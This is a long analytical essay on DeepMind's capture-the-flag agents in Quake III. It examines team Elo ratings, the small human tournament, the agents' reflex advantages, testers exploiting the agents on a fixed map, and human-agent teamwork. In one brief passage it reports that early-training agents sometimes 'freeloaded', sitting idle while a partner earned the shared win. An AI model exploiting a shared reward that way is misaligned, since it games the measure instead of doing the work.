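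The 74 per cent figure for FTW agents is most likely the chance that an agent's team wins when random players fill the other places. Jaderberg and colleagues drew the teams for their table of win probabilities from a mixed set of agents, bots and people. The figure can't be the agents' win rate against strong players, because the strong players' figure is 52 per cent and the two add up to more than 100. This reading would also explain why, as PCGamesN noted, the agents' figure fell to about 65 per cent in larger teams, since one player has less influence in a team of four than in a team of two.

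### Adding up a team

Arpad Elo's rating system for chess converts the difference between two players' ratings into a chance of winning. Jaderberg and colleagues extended it to teams by assuming that a team's strength is the sum of its members' ratings. For two against two, the formula is

P(blue wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), with D = (b₁ + b₂) − (r₁ + r₂)

where b₁ and b₂ are the ratings of the blue players and r₁ and r₂ those of the red players. The researchers looked for the ratings that made the recorded results most likely, counting a draw as half a win. The margin of victory has no effect, so a 1–0 win counts as much as a 20–0 win.

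Suppose both blue players are rated 200 points above both red players. Then D is 400, and blue's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 0.1), or 91 per cent. If one blue player is rated 200 points above the other three players, who are rated equally, D is 200 and the chance is 76 per cent.

This formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 100 points to everyone's rating would change no prediction. To fix the scale, the researchers set the rating of Bot 4, the second strongest of five levels of scripted bot, to 1000. Bot 4 has the same top setting for aiming skill as Bot 5, but it reacts more slowly and lacks Bot 5's extra shields. An agent that pressed buttons at random had a rating near 500.

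On this scale, according to Wan, the FTW agent reached 1600, strong human players 1300 and average human players 1050. In a team of two, the lead counts twice, so a lead of 300 points gives a higher chance of winning than the 85 per cent it would give in chess. The table shows what the formula predicts from these ratings.

| Match | Rating gap between the teams | Predicted chance that the first team wins |
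|---|---|---|
| Two FTW agents against two strong players | 600 | 97% |
| Two FTW agents against two average players | 1,100 | 99.8% |
| Two strong players against two average players | 500 | 95% |
| Two average players against two Bot 4s | 100 | 64% |

### What the sum leaves out

A player who helps every partner play better will earn a high rating, because their teams win regardless of who else is on them. However, the formula does not account for pairs who do better together than their separate records suggest. For example, two players rated 1000 might win half their matches with strangers but three-quarters together, because they have perfected the relay from the fetch game, in which one waits at the enemy base while the other runs home. The formula would still give them a 50 per cent chance of beating two other players rated 1000.

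To represent such a pair, the formula would need an extra term:

strength of blue = b₁ + b₂ + c₁₂

where c₁₂ is what the two gain, or lose, by playing together. The team Elo formula in effect sets every c to zero. There is a practical reason for that: 30 players form 435 possible pairs, and random mixing brings any one pair together only rarely. But DeepMind could have estimated the term for kinds of player, since FTW agents, simpler agents and people form only six kinds of pair. Capture the flag attracted researchers partly because it requires teamwork, and the headline rating cannot separate this part of teamwork from individual skill.

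The sum may still be a fair approximation. It predicts that a team of one FTW agent and one average person has a 4 per cent chance of beating two FTW agents, and mixed teams in the tournament won 5 per cent of such matches. This is a weak check, because the same matches may have been used to calculate the ratings.

Adding ratings is also the usual practice in commercial games. Dehpanah, Ghori and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Team Skill Aggregation in Online Competitive Games*, trace it to TrueSkill, Microsoft's rating system, and compare it with two alternatives. One treats a team as equal to its best member and the other treats it as equal to its worst. The choice makes a large difference even with identical ratings:

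| How to rate a team | One member 200 points ahead | Both members 200 points ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of both ratings | 76% | 91% |
| Best member's rating | 76% | 76% |
| Worst member's rating | 50% | 76% |

Dehpanah and colleagues tested the three rules on more than 100,000 matches in PlayerUnknown's Battlegrounds, League of Legends and Counter-Strike. The best member's rating was the better predictor in most cases. For all players in League of Legends, Elo picked the winner 50 per cent of the time with the best member's rating and 49 per cent with the sum, no better than chance. Among the best players, the figures were 76 and 61 per cent. The results suggest that nobody should assume the sum is the best rule, but they don't show that DeepMind should have used the best member's rating, because these games and their roles are different from those in DeepMind's work. Neither alternative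 to the sum has a term for how well two players work together.

### Cycles and near-copies

A single rating ranks players from best to worst. This ranking fails if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock, paper, scissors. All three get the same rating, so the formula predicts an even match every time, although each result is certain.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) describes a real case among three Go programs. The paper came out of DeepMind a month before the Quake III preprint, and Thore Graepel co-wrote both. The programs were a version of AlphaGo with a value network, which estimates who is winning, a version with a policy network, which suggests moves, and a rival program called Zen.

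| Match | Elo's prediction for the first program | Actual win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 41% | 70% |
| Policy version against Zen | 67% | 100% |
| Zen against value version | 42% | 60% |

Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two matches out of three. Something similar could happen in capture the flag if two attacking players beat a cautious pair but lose to a pair who ambush them in the corridors. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) lists StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Age of Empires II as games in which people have observed cycles.

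The FTW agent's lead over the 40 people in DeepMind's tournament can't be the result of a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because a player who beats everyone in the pool is not part of a cycle within it. But its rating of 1600 doesn't show whether someone outside the pool could beat it with an unfamiliar style of play, and on one map two professional games testers did learn to beat it.

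Elo can also make inaccurate predictions when the order of strength is clear. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55 per cent of the time, B beats C 52 per cent of the time and A beats C 90 per cent of the time. Based on the first two results, Elo would predict that A beats C only 57 per cent of the time. No set of ratings fits all three results, so the fitted ratings are a compromise that depends on how often each match appears in the data. Adding near-copies of one player shifts everybody's rating and can make the errors much larger. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that an agent's rating rises if the pool contains many copies of a player it beats.

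DeepMind's pool contained many near-copies because it included snapshots of the same agents at different stages of training. It is hard to say how much this affected the ratings. It would matter little for the wide gap between the agent and average players, but more for the exact position of strong players.

The choice of method can decide whether a program counts as better than people. Balduzzi and colleagues re-examined Atari results with a method that gives no extra weight to redundant games or agents. Under this method, people tied with the best agents, so the researchers suggested that agents did not yet play better than people.

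### Forty people, seven games each

DeepMind's human tournament involved 40 people with experience of first-person games, in five groups of eight. After receiving instructions on the rules and the game, each person played two practice games against Bot 3, the mid-level scripted bot. They then played seven test games in random teams, with and against other people, FTW agents and the version of FTW without two timescales. Nobody knew which of the other players were agents, and the people could not communicate with each other. The matches used indoor maps of the larger size used in training, with layouts that neither the people nor the agents had seen before.

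Two FTW agents captured an average of 16 more flags per five-minute game than two people did. No team of two people beat a team of two agents.

The tournament was small, which limited what it could measure. Forty people played seven games each, filling 280 places. A match could include one to four people, so between 70 and 280 matches included people. People, FTW agents and simpler agents can form 15 kinds of match that include at least one person, so there were fewer than 19 matches of each kind on average. If 20 matches pitted two people against two agents, people could have won none of them and still have a true win rate of up to about 14 per cent.

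The flag margin is better evidence than the win rate because each match yields only one win or loss. A difference of 16 flags comes from many separate successes, so it is unlikely to result from chance in a few matches. The agents clearly outplayed these people under these conditions.

The conditions did not favour the people, however. They had ten minutes to practise DeepMind's modified game, while each agent had trained on about 450,000 games. Experience with other shooters would help them aim and move, but perhaps help less with timing flag returns or recognising the mazes. They also could not talk to each other, as people normally do in team games. The rule was even-handed, since the agents had no private channel either, but only the people lost a way of coordinating that they were used to.

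### How strong were the strong players?

Seven games are too few to rate one person. Someone who wins four of them could have a true win rate anywhere from about 18 to 90 per cent. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore pooled the 40 people into two groups "according to their individual performances" and gave each group one rating. They called the top eight people (20 per cent) "strong" and the other 32 "average".

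Even the pooled figures are imprecise. Eight people with seven games each make 56 appearances, and a win rate near 50 per cent over that many has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. The true margin is probably wider, because players in the same match share its result.

Sorting people by performance also creates a difference between groups that comes from luck. Suppose 40 equally good players each play seven games, with an even chance of winning each one. The luckiest eight will win more than five games on average, and the rest about three. If the researchers sorted people by the same games that they used for the ratings, some of the difference between 1300 and 1050 is due to luck. This makes the strong group look better than it was, which understates the agent's skill relative to theirs. The same eight might not be the top players in a second tournament.

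Pooling also hides the best individual. The comparison with "strong" players uses a group of eight, one of whom might have been far better than the other seven.

The choice of comparison group determines when the agent reached "human level". In a chart that Jaderberg and colleagues published in 2019, the agent passed the average group after about 100,000 training games and the strong group after about 180,000. By the end of training it was ahead of both, though comparing it with a stronger group might have changed the conclusion. If the 40 players were typical of people with experience of shooters, the strong group was on average at about the 90th percentile of such people. PCGamesN nevertheless wrote that the agents could reliably beat "some of the best human players".

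The gap in skill between good amateurs and the best professionals can be large. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) describes an example from Dota 2, a strategy game for two teams of five. In 2018, an agent from the AI company OpenAI beat semi-professional players in the 99th percentile, then lost to professionals at the game's biggest event of the year. A new version beat the world champions in April 2019. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days, and it won 99.4 per cent of its competitive games, although one team beat it ten times in a row. A small trial against champions could easily have missed that weakness.

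Some researchers would want the reference group to include novices, who would be much easier to beat than DeepMind's 40 people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, with both doing the same tasks under the same conditions. For a shooter, many people in that sample would never have played one, so beating them would be weak evidence of skill. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that the whole world's population, including babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, may set an easier standard than a group of educated, healthy people. It recommends comparing AI with different human groups on a common scale.

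The rating scale anchored to Bot 4 could have served this purpose. Players with a known rank on a public ladder would have been the most useful addition, because a rank compares them with a large population of active players and doesn't depend on seven games in a laboratory. DeepMind could then have reported, for example, that its agent matched the top 5 per cent or the top 0.1 per cent of players. Professional Quake players would have set the highest standard, though they would have lost some of their advantage in an unfamiliar version of the game with new maps and random partners.

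The preprint gives the number of people but only a vague account of their experience, and it does not explain how DeepMind recruited them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a later reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, recommends reporting all three and calculating in advance how many people a comparison needs. Forty people were probably enough to establish a lead of 16 flags, but too few to show how the agent would do against the best players. In DeepMind's later figures, strong players won 21 per cent of their games against agents with slowed reactions and intermediate players won 12 per cent, which suggests how much the result depends on the opponent.

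## Does the agent win by reflexes or by strategy?

The FTW agents tagged opponents faster and more accurately than the people they beat. Jaderberg and colleagues acknowledged that this might explain the wins, so they tested the idea by making some of a trained agent's tags fail and later by training new agents with a built-in delay. They concluded that speed and accuracy were "only one factor" in the agents' success, but judging by their figures, it was probably a large one.

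### What each side could see and do

In the preprint's main text, Jaderberg and colleagues describe the agent as using the same interface as human players, but they list several differences in the supplement. People had a better picture and finer controls, although the agents made better use of theirs.

| | FTW agent | People | Who has the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 84 × 84 pixels | Higher resolution | People |
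| New pictures per second | 15 | 60 | People |
| Turning | Two speeds each way | Any speed | People |
| Average time from an opponent's appearance to an attempted tag | 258 ms | 559 ms | Agent |
| Average time to a successful tag | 233 ms | 627 ms | Agent |
| Tag attempts that hit | 80% | 48% | Agent |
| Share of tags made from more than 5 map units away | 0.5% | 17% | People |

The agent's coarse image probably explains much of the last row. An opponent a third of a map unit wide, seen from five units away, is about 3 pixels wide in the agent's image but about 64 on a 1,920-pixel-wide screen with the same 90-degree view. *Psychlab* (2018) describes a similar weakness in UNREAL, an earlier DeepMind agent that shares some training methods with the FTW agent. UNREAL learned more quickly about large targets than small ones, and it improved when the researchers gave it a simple imitation of the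 sharp centre of human vision. Coarse turning would also make long shots less accurate, since the same error in angle causes a wider miss at a distance.

People gain little from the extra images, because a new image arrives every 17 milliseconds and they need more than 200 milliseconds to respond to one.

### Timing a tag

Jaderberg and colleagues could not measure reaction time directly in a full game, so they measured the time between an opponent appearing anywhere in the player's view and the player trying to tag that opponent. At the time of the attempt, the opponent had to be within a 10-degree cone at the centre of the view.

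For both agents and people, opponents entered the cone within 200 milliseconds on average. This was partly luck, because a player may already be facing the right way. The main difference was how long they then took to attempt a tag. People took at least another 360 milliseconds or so, while the agent may have needed as little as 60, about the length of one of its steps.

The human players were not unusually slow. Blur Busters' *Input Lag and the Limits of Human Reflex, Part 1* gives a median of about 270 milliseconds, including equipment delay, for a popular online test in which people respond as soon as the screen changes colour. Reactions take longer when people have to choose a response, and a player in capture the flag has to tell opponents from teammates and then aim.

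These timings describe close fights against Bot 3. The researchers left out opponents more than 1.5 map units away, so the figures exclude the long-range encounters in which people did better.

Strong human players did not react significantly faster than average ones. With only eight people in the strong group, the test could easily have missed a difference. But if there was none, something other than reaction time made the strong players better. Stronger agents, however, generally responded faster.

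### Spoiling the agent's tags

In one handicap test, the researchers discarded some of the agent's successful tags at random, as if they had missed. Discarding half of them reduced accuracy from 80 to 40 per cent, a little below the human figure, and lowered the agents' chance of beating a pair of Bot 3s from about 100 to 90 per cent.

In the other test, the researchers discarded some of the agent's attempts to tag, so it often had to try again a step or more later. The win rate did not change until the average time to a successful tag exceeded 375 milliseconds, and it had fallen to 85 per cent at 448 milliseconds. The agent was still much faster than the human average of 627 milliseconds, so the test doesn't show how it would do at human speed. Discarding more than 90 per cent of attempts did not slow the successful tags any further, perhaps because most encounters ended before a later attempt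 could succeed.

When the agents' accuracy was close to that of people, they still beat Bot 3 more often than people did, but Jaderberg and colleagues note in brackets that the average margin in flags was comparable. The margin deserves more attention than that, because it counts every capture, while a win rate near 100 per cent can hide a large change in the quality of play. The margins were comparable even though the agents probably still reacted faster than people.

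The researchers imposed the handicaps after training, so the agent had no chance to adapt to them. An agent trained with poor aim might have learned to avoid fights. The researchers therefore describe the results as a lower bound on what a handicapped agent could do.

The choice of opponent is a bigger problem. Bot 3 has half the maximum aiming skill and follows fixed rules, so it will not challenge an agent more often when the agent starts to miss. The agent was also so far ahead that it could lose much of its advantage and still win.

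The tournament's rating formula suggests that the agent can win 90 per cent of its games against Bot 3 and still have lost much of its skill. A 90 per cent chance of winning corresponds to a lead of about 190 points per player. Bot 3 is weaker than Bot 4, whose rating is fixed at 1000, so the agent with 40 per cent accuracy would rate below 1190. That is far below its full rating of 1600. It is also below the strong group's 1300, so the agent might well have lost to them. This is a rough estimate, because a rating based on one opponent may not carry over to others.

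### Agents that react late

In the later study, Jaderberg and colleagues trained agents that always saw the game 267 milliseconds (four steps) late. These agents could learn to compensate, for example by aiming at where an opponent would soon be. The agents in the 40-person tournament had no such delay, although PBS's *DeepMind AI agents team up to trounce humans at video games* describes it as if they did.

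The 267-millisecond delay was reasonable because adding it to the original agent's 258 milliseconds gives 525, close to the 559 that people took to attempt a tag.

A delay can also make learning harder. *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes fighting-game agents that coped with a delay of two or four frames but played much worse at around six to ten frames (100 to 167 milliseconds). The researchers suspected that slower reactions were only part of the cause, since a delay also makes it harder to tell which action earned a reward. They expected recurrent networks to handle delays better, and the FTW agent has two.

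The delayed agents still outperformed every human group. Strong players won 21 per cent of their games against them, and the professional testers, who did best, won 30 per cent. It is less clear how much the delay weakened the agents. By the rating formula, a 21 per cent win rate implies that the agents led strong players by about 115 points each, compared with 300 in the original tournament. If the two groups of strong players were similar, the delay removed more than half of the lead. But on changing maps, the testers had already won 25 per cent of their games against agents without a delay, so the delay made little difference to their win rate. Both comparisons are uncertain because the players' practice and the make-up of the teams may have differed.

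Counts of players' actions in these games are the best evidence that the agents had more than fast reactions. Agents with delayed reactions made about as many tags as people did but captured, picked up and recovered flags more often, so some of their advantage must have come from outside the fights.

Any advantage the agents have beyond reflexes need not come from strategy, in the sense of reading opponents or planning with a teammate. They may take shorter routes and lose less time in the maze. The original agents did well at fetch, which has no opponents, but Jaderberg and colleagues give no human score for fetch, so we don't know how much of the agents' advantage comes from running flags efficiently.

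The delay also left the agents with other physical advantages. It did not change their aim, and similar numbers of tags do not imply similar accuracy, because one side may have fired more often. The delay was constant, so an agent could learn its exact timing, while a person's reaction time varies with attention and tiredness.

The FTW agent also acted more often than people do. *At Human Speed* (2018) reports that top professionals at the strategy game StarCraft rarely exceed 400 actions a minute, while a typical learning agent acting on every second frame takes 1,800. The FTW agent took 900. Many of these would only have continued a movement, as a person does by holding down a key, so the count exaggerates the difference. Still, the agent could keep correcting its course at that rate for a whole match without tiring.

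Reaction time alone is a poor measure, as a case from Dota 2 shows. According to Canaan and colleagues, OpenAI's agents had a reaction time of 200 milliseconds, in theory comparable to a person's. But the AI researcher Mike Cook pointed out that the agents interrupted spells and combined powerful abilities in ways that seemed impossible for people.

### Seven kinds of fairness

Canaan, Salge, Togelius and Nealen proposed seven dimensions for judging whether a contest between a person and a program is fair. The table applies them to DeepMind's original tournament.

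| Dimension | What should be equal | In capture the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What the players perceive | People had a sharper and more frequent picture. The agent could use all of its image equally well, while human vision is sharp only at the centre. |
| Output | Available actions, speed and precision | People could turn more finely. The agent was faster and more accurate, and had no physical controls to operate. |
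| Experience | Time spent on this game and similar ones | The agent had played about 450,000 games. People had two practice games, plus years of other shooters in some cases. |
| Knowledge | Facts and advice compiled by others | People received the rules. The agent did not, but its designers had marked 13 events as good or bad. |
| Compute | Computing power | The agent ran on an ordinary desktop during matches, after training on 1,920 games at a time. There is no agreed way to compare this with a brain. |
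| Psychological | Effects of fear, joy and fatigue | Only people could get nervous or tired. |
| Common sense | General knowledge of the world | People already knew what flags, doors and teams were. The agent had to learn how to deal with them. |

DeepMind's delay addresses only the speed of output, which is one part of one row in the table. The gap in experience may be just as important, and giving the human players a few days of practice would have been an easy way to narrow it a little.

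Canaan and colleagues argue that a completely fair contest is impossible unless the program is essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human with a human history. They also conclude that success in any single game doesn't demonstrate human-level intelligence. They still see value in such results because a first success often leads to systems that depend less on fast reactions or human expertise. The delayed FTW agents are an example.

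They are probably right about complete fairness, but researchers don't need it to find out whether agents win because of their aim. They only need to equalise aim and see whether the agents still win, even if the agents remain inhuman in every other respect.

### Is quick shooting a skill or a shortcut?

One reading of the results is that speed and precision are part of being good at a shooter. Canaan and colleagues compare chess, which would be unfair if physically stronger people received better pieces, with weightlifting, where nobody objects that the strong have an advantage. People who play shooters practise their aim for years, and no tournament slows down a player for having fast reflexes. Game designers do sometimes add delay to make online matches fair. Tokey, Boudaoud and colleagues (2026) tested a method that delays players with fast connections when they interact with players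 on slower ones. But this compensates for unequal networks, not for differences in human reflexes.

Precision can also be useful outside games. After critics faulted DeepMind's StarCraft agent for controlling many units with inhuman efficiency, the commentator Haomiao Huang argued that finding a strategy that exploits such an advantage is good in research meant for real-world problems.

The opposing reading is that the agents shot so well that they needed little strategy. A player who wins most close fights can take an obvious route to the flag and survive mistakes that would make a slower player lose. The comparable flag margins at human accuracy support this reading. The delayed agents' extra flag captures count against it only if they came from decisions rather than quick running.

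Whether the agent's reflexes should count depends on the claim. If DeepMind claims only that its agent beat these 40 people at this game, they count, as they would for a human winner. To show that agents learned teamwork and strategy at a human level, researchers would first have to remove the agents' shooting advantage from the comparison. So far, the evidence for the narrower claim is much better.

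A direct test would make tagging the same for both sides. For example, a tag could succeed only once the opponent had been in the central cone for half a second, and then with a 50 per cent chance. The researchers would retrain the agents under this rule and give the people several days to practise. About 400 independent matches between human and agent pairs would measure the win rate to within roughly five percentage points.

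If the agents' advantage disappeared, it had come from their shooting. If they still won easily, they must be better at moving or deciding, and a fetch match between the same pairs would help show which. If the agents led by a similar proportion in fetch, their wins probably came from efficient running. If people kept up with them in fetch but lost when opponents were present, that would be good evidence that the agents were winning by strategy.

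## Can people outwit the agent or work with it?

The 40 people in DeepMind's tournament each played seven test games and did not know which players were agents, so they had little chance to find a weakness. In a separate study by Jaderberg and colleagues, two professional games testers played as a team against a fixed pair of FTW agents and could talk as much as they liked. The testers learned to beat the agents on one map, but they mostly lost when the map changed every game.

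### Six hours on one map

The researchers chose a particularly complex map that the agents had not trained on. The testers first played exploratory games to study the agents' preferred routes and draw maps. They then planned flag runs that avoided those routes, and communicated precisely during them. After six hours of practice and experiment, the testers won consistently. Six hours allows at most 72 five-minute games, while each agent had played about 450,000.

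This strategy let the testers avoid meeting the agents, so they did not have to match the agents' best skill, which was fast and accurate shooting.

The agents could not respond, because their networks stopped changing when training ended. An agent could remember things within a game, such as the way to the enemy base, but DeepMind described no way for it to carry a lesson into the next game. If avoiding a certain corridor worked once, it would probably work again. Human opponents could have noticed the pattern after a few losses and changed their routes.

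Some of the testers' success may be due to the map itself. The researchers give no score for the testers' first games on it, so we don't know whether the agents were ahead at the start, or by how much.

### A new map every game

In the second test, the game generated a new map each time, as in training. The testers won 25 per cent of these games, drew 6.3 per cent and lost the rest. Those percentages fit four wins, one draw and 11 losses in 16 games, but they would also fit 32 or 48 games. If there were only 16, the testers' true win rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 52 per cent.

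The testers were better than the agents at adapting to an opponent over many games, and they could still learn the agents' general habits, but this was not enough to win consistently. Their earlier strategy depended on knowing the agents' routes, which now changed before the testers could learn them. The agents had practised finding their way around new maps throughout training and were good at adapting to a new one within a game.

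The first map was unusually complex as well as fixed, so two things changed between the tests. Six hours on a single ordinary maze would have shown more clearly how much the testers gained from repetition. DeepMind's later work on the full game of Quake III weakly suggests that familiar maps favour people. It included maps that professionals play, and in 2019 Jaderberg and colleagues wrote that their agents were "starting to challenge" DeepMind's own researchers in test matches. But the full game also has more equipment to master, so the maps may not be what helped people.

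The main text of the preprint reports only the 25 per cent win rate after "twelve hours of practice". The wins on the fixed map appear in the supplement. IEEE Spectrum reported both results and pointed out that the *Science* paper did not describe the testers' success. TechSpot's *AI doesn't just beat humans in Quake III, it's more cooperative, too* wrongly called the testers professional gamers. Games testers look for faults for a living, which suits this task but doesn't make them top players. They may have known this game unusually well, though. The preprint's acknowledgements list two people for taking part in the "exploitation study", and one of them, Amir Sadik, co-wrote the paper that introduced DeepMind Lab.

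### Why a high win rate can hide a weakness

Suppose an agent wins 95 per cent of its games against ordinary play but only 10 per cent against one unusual strategy. If one opponent in 100 uses that strategy, the agent wins about 94 per cent overall, and nobody looking at that figure would suspect a problem. Once the strategy becomes known, every opponent can use it, and the agent's win rate could drop to 10 per cent.

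In symbols, a tournament measures

average win rate = Σ q(s) w(s)

where w(s) is the agent's chance of winning against strategy s, and q(s) is the share of games in which opponents use that strategy. The worst case is the smallest w(s), however rare the strategy is. An agent is exploitable if opponents can find a strategy that makes w(s) much lower than the average. More games against the same kind of opponent make the average more precise but say nothing about strategies that those opponents never try.

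OpenAI's Dota 2 agent lost only about 42 of more than 7,000 public games. One team beat it ten times in a row, accounting for roughly a quarter of those losses.

A program can also search for such weaknesses. Czempin (2022) describes experiments with simulated robots in which researchers froze a strong agent and used reinforcement learning to train an adversary against it. The adversary learned to exploit its victim after 3 per cent as many training steps as the victim had. For an FTW agent, that would be 60 million steps, or about 13,000 games. An adversary for capture the flag might need many more, because the robot contests had only two players. Jaderberg and colleagues do not report trying to train one.

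Czempin calls this vulnerability surprising because self-play already trains an agent against an opponent trying to beat it. The agent probably remains vulnerable because its opponent tries only what it has learned to do, and a copy of the agent shares many of its habits. DeepMind's population of 30 gave each agent more varied opponents, but all 30 learned from games against each other, so none had trained against a pair of people with a hand-drawn map.

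### What a good search needs

The tournament and the testers' study differed in almost every condition that helps people find a weakness.

| | Tournament players | Testers |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Two games against Bot 3 | Six hours on one map, twelve hours in all |
| Opponents | A random mix, with the agents unidentified | The same two agents |
| Partner | Chosen at random | The same person |
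| Communication | None | Unrestricted |
| Aim | Play the assigned matches | Find a strategy that exploits the agents |

People can tell an agent's habits from coincidences by playing against it repeatedly. If it takes the left-hand corridor in nine games out of ten, it will probably do so again. Communication also matters because some weaknesses take two people to exploit. For example, one may have to draw an agent away while the other takes the flag.

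Incentives can affect whether players find an agent's weaknesses. A player who wants to win every match has little reason to spend a game watching where the opponents go. The testers could accept losing exploratory games because their job was to find a weakness. A prize for the first team to win, say, eight games out of ten would give other players a similar reason to experiment.

It also helps to have many people searching for weaknesses. Two testers on one team share one set of ideas, so their failure to find a winning strategy on changing maps doesn't show that none exists. OpenAI learned about its agent's weakness because it let the public play for four days.

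### With an agent on your side

The tournament also put people and agents on the same team. A person and an agent together won 5 per cent of their matches against two agents, while pairs of people won none. Jaderberg and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents could cooperate with partners they had never met. Lu (2019) also reports, in *DeepMind's AI gamer is a better teammate than human players*, that mixed pairs did better than pairs of people.

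Individual skill could explain both results. The team Elo formula does not account for teamwork, yet it predicts that mixed pairs would win about 6 per cent of their matches against two agents. That prediction includes the one person in five who counted as strong. Mixed pairs actually won 5 per cent, which is no better than predicted and may represent only one or two wins. The formula also gives a mixed pair a 96 per cent chance of beating two average players. To show cooperation, mixed pairs would have to do better than their members' ratings predict.

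A team can do well without much teamwork, as happened early in DeepMind's training. Jaderberg told Lu that when agents trained in fixed pairs, one could become a "freeloader" and sit in a corner doing nothing. Teammates share the win, so an idle agent with a strong partner still does well. The researchers dealt with this by pairing agents at random.

Random pairing rewards an agent for being useful to many partners, but the agent might achieve this by playing the same way with all of them. In The New York Times' *DeepMind Can Now Beat Us at Multiplayer Games, Too* (2019), Wojciech Czarnecki of DeepMind made the stronger claim that the agents "can adapt to teammates with arbitrary skills", which the win rates alone can't support.

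Later experiments suggest that an AI player can be as skilled as a person but a worse teammate. University of Newcastle's *The best team player* (2023) describes a game like Pong in which researchers matched the AI player's skill to that of the human players. Teams of two people still outperformed mixed teams, which the university attributes to people's better intuition about their partners. The agents were much simpler than DeepMind's. According to *Human Performance in Competitive and Collaborative Human–Machine Teams*, one learned from a reward for each hit, and the other two calculated where the ball would arrive. The experiment therefore doesn't show how good a partner an FTW agent would be at equal skill, but it gives a reason to test this.

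A strong agent may be bad for its partner. In *Human–AI collaboration*, where people and agents pursued targets together, the agent that scored highest ignored the person's intentions, and people scored lowest when they played with it. In capture the flag, an agent that always grabs the flag first could raise the team's score but leave its partner with little to do.

### What the players thought

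In a survey reported by Jaderberg and colleagues, tournament participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players. PBS reported that most of the teammates people preferred were machines. Czarnecki suggested to Lu that the agents may have been more goal-directed and cooperative.

One clear strength of the survey is that players did not know who was an agent, so they could not simply favour or punish machines. But DeepMind's public summary doesn't give the question, the rating scale or the number of answers. A small average difference on a five-point scale would mean much less than a large majority choosing the agents.

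It's also unclear whether the players were rating cooperation or skill. Someone whose partner keeps capturing flags may call that partner collaborative because the team is winning. The human partners were at a disadvantage too, because they had barely practised this version of the game and could not explain what they were doing. The researchers could have separated skill from cooperation by comparing ratings for agents and people who contributed about equally to their teams.

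People do not always like a capable AI partner. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested an agent trained to play with unfamiliar teammates at Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and must rely on hints. Participants played one series with this agent and another with a rule-based bot, without knowing which was which. They scored no better with the trained agent and consistently hated playing with it, even when the team did well. Participants found it unpredictable and unreliable.

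The difference between the games may explain the different reactions. A hint in Hanabi is useless if your partner misunderstands it, whereas a partner in capture the flag can help you by tagging an opponent even if neither of you knows the other's plan. DeepMind's survey is evidence that people liked these agents in a game that demands little mutual understanding, but it would be risky to expect the same in games that demand more.

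Surveys like DeepMind's are still worth running. McKee, Bai and Fiske point out that studies of people working with trained agents have mostly measured task performance, which can obscure differences in trust and preference.

### Is it teamwork?

When *Science* published the study, Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech, told The New York Times that the agents were not really collaborating. In his view, they only responded to events in the game, whereas human players trade messages. He added that "strategy and coordination in Quake are simple".

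The lack of messages is a weak reason to deny that the agents cooperate. The tournament's human players could not exchange messages either, and people often cooperate silently, as when one footballer runs into space and another passes the ball. But Riedl was right that something was missing, because the agents never had to propose a plan, agree on it or change it together. The testers did all of this, and it helped them win on the fixed map.

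Max Jaderberg declined to define teamwork but gave The New York Times an example. One agent will wait in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear, which he said "is only possible if it is relying on its teammates". The flag reappears when the teammate captures it, but also when the teammate drops it and an opponent touches it, so the tactic can work even if the teammate fails to bring the flag home. The agent may simply have learned that waiting there often leads to a flag, without thinking about its teammate. Jaderberg and colleagues found that this behaviour appeared early in training, when the agents also placed a high value on picking up the flag, which is consistent with a simple habit.

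The Times also described agents racing to the enemy base when a teammate was about to capture the flag. This is better evidence because the agent's action depends on what its teammate is doing. The agents' relay in the fetch game supports the same conclusion.

DeepMind's other evidence is that agents stopped following each other and defended their base more as training went on. This fits a division of labour, but the growing penalty for enemy captures could also have taught each agent to defend regardless of its partner. The researchers measured these behaviours in games where two copies of the same agent played against scripted bots, so the results can't show whether an agent changes roles to suit a human partner.

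Researchers could test this by giving an agent a teammate that defends in half of the games and attacks in the other half. If the agent attacks more when its teammate defends and defends more when its teammate attacks, it is coordinating in a useful sense, whether or not it has anything like a plan. If it plays the same way in both cases, its apparent teamwork is mostly a set of good individual habits.

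Agents that coordinate well with each other may still be strange partners for people. Jaderberg and colleagues compared how often agents and people showed each type of behaviour, and found that the FTW agent most resembled people after 200,000 training games, less than halfway through its training. After that, the agent kept getting stronger but became less like a human player.

A recent experiment found a similar gap in a first-person game about herding cattle. In *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies in Human-Agent Teaming* (November 2026), bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues paired each of 62 students with one of three kinds of agent. The first followed rules based on how people choose which animal to chase, the second had trained alongside the first, and the third had learned through self-play. All three moved the same way, so only their choices of target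 differed. Pairs coordinated most like two people when the agent was rule-based, and least when it had learned through self-play.

FTW agents trained with a varied population, which may have made them easier to work with than agents trained only with copies of themselves. Bin Kamruddin and colleagues measured how closely each pair resembled two people, which is different from how well the pair herded, so an unusual partner can still be useful.

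## How have agents fared in commercial shooters?

By 2019 DeepMind had moved its agents from capture the flag to the full game of Quake III. Jaderberg and colleagues reported that the agents could play several modes and maps "competitively" and were starting to challenge the company's researchers.

This claim is much weaker than the one for capture the flag and came with far less evidence. DeepMind covered the full game in two sentences of its announcement and called the results initial. It didn't give scores, the number of matches, or how good the researchers were at Quake. An agent could be "starting to challenge" its opponents whether it wins one match in five or nearly half. If the agents had been winning comfortably, DeepMind would probably have said so.

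### Learning Counter-Strike from recordings

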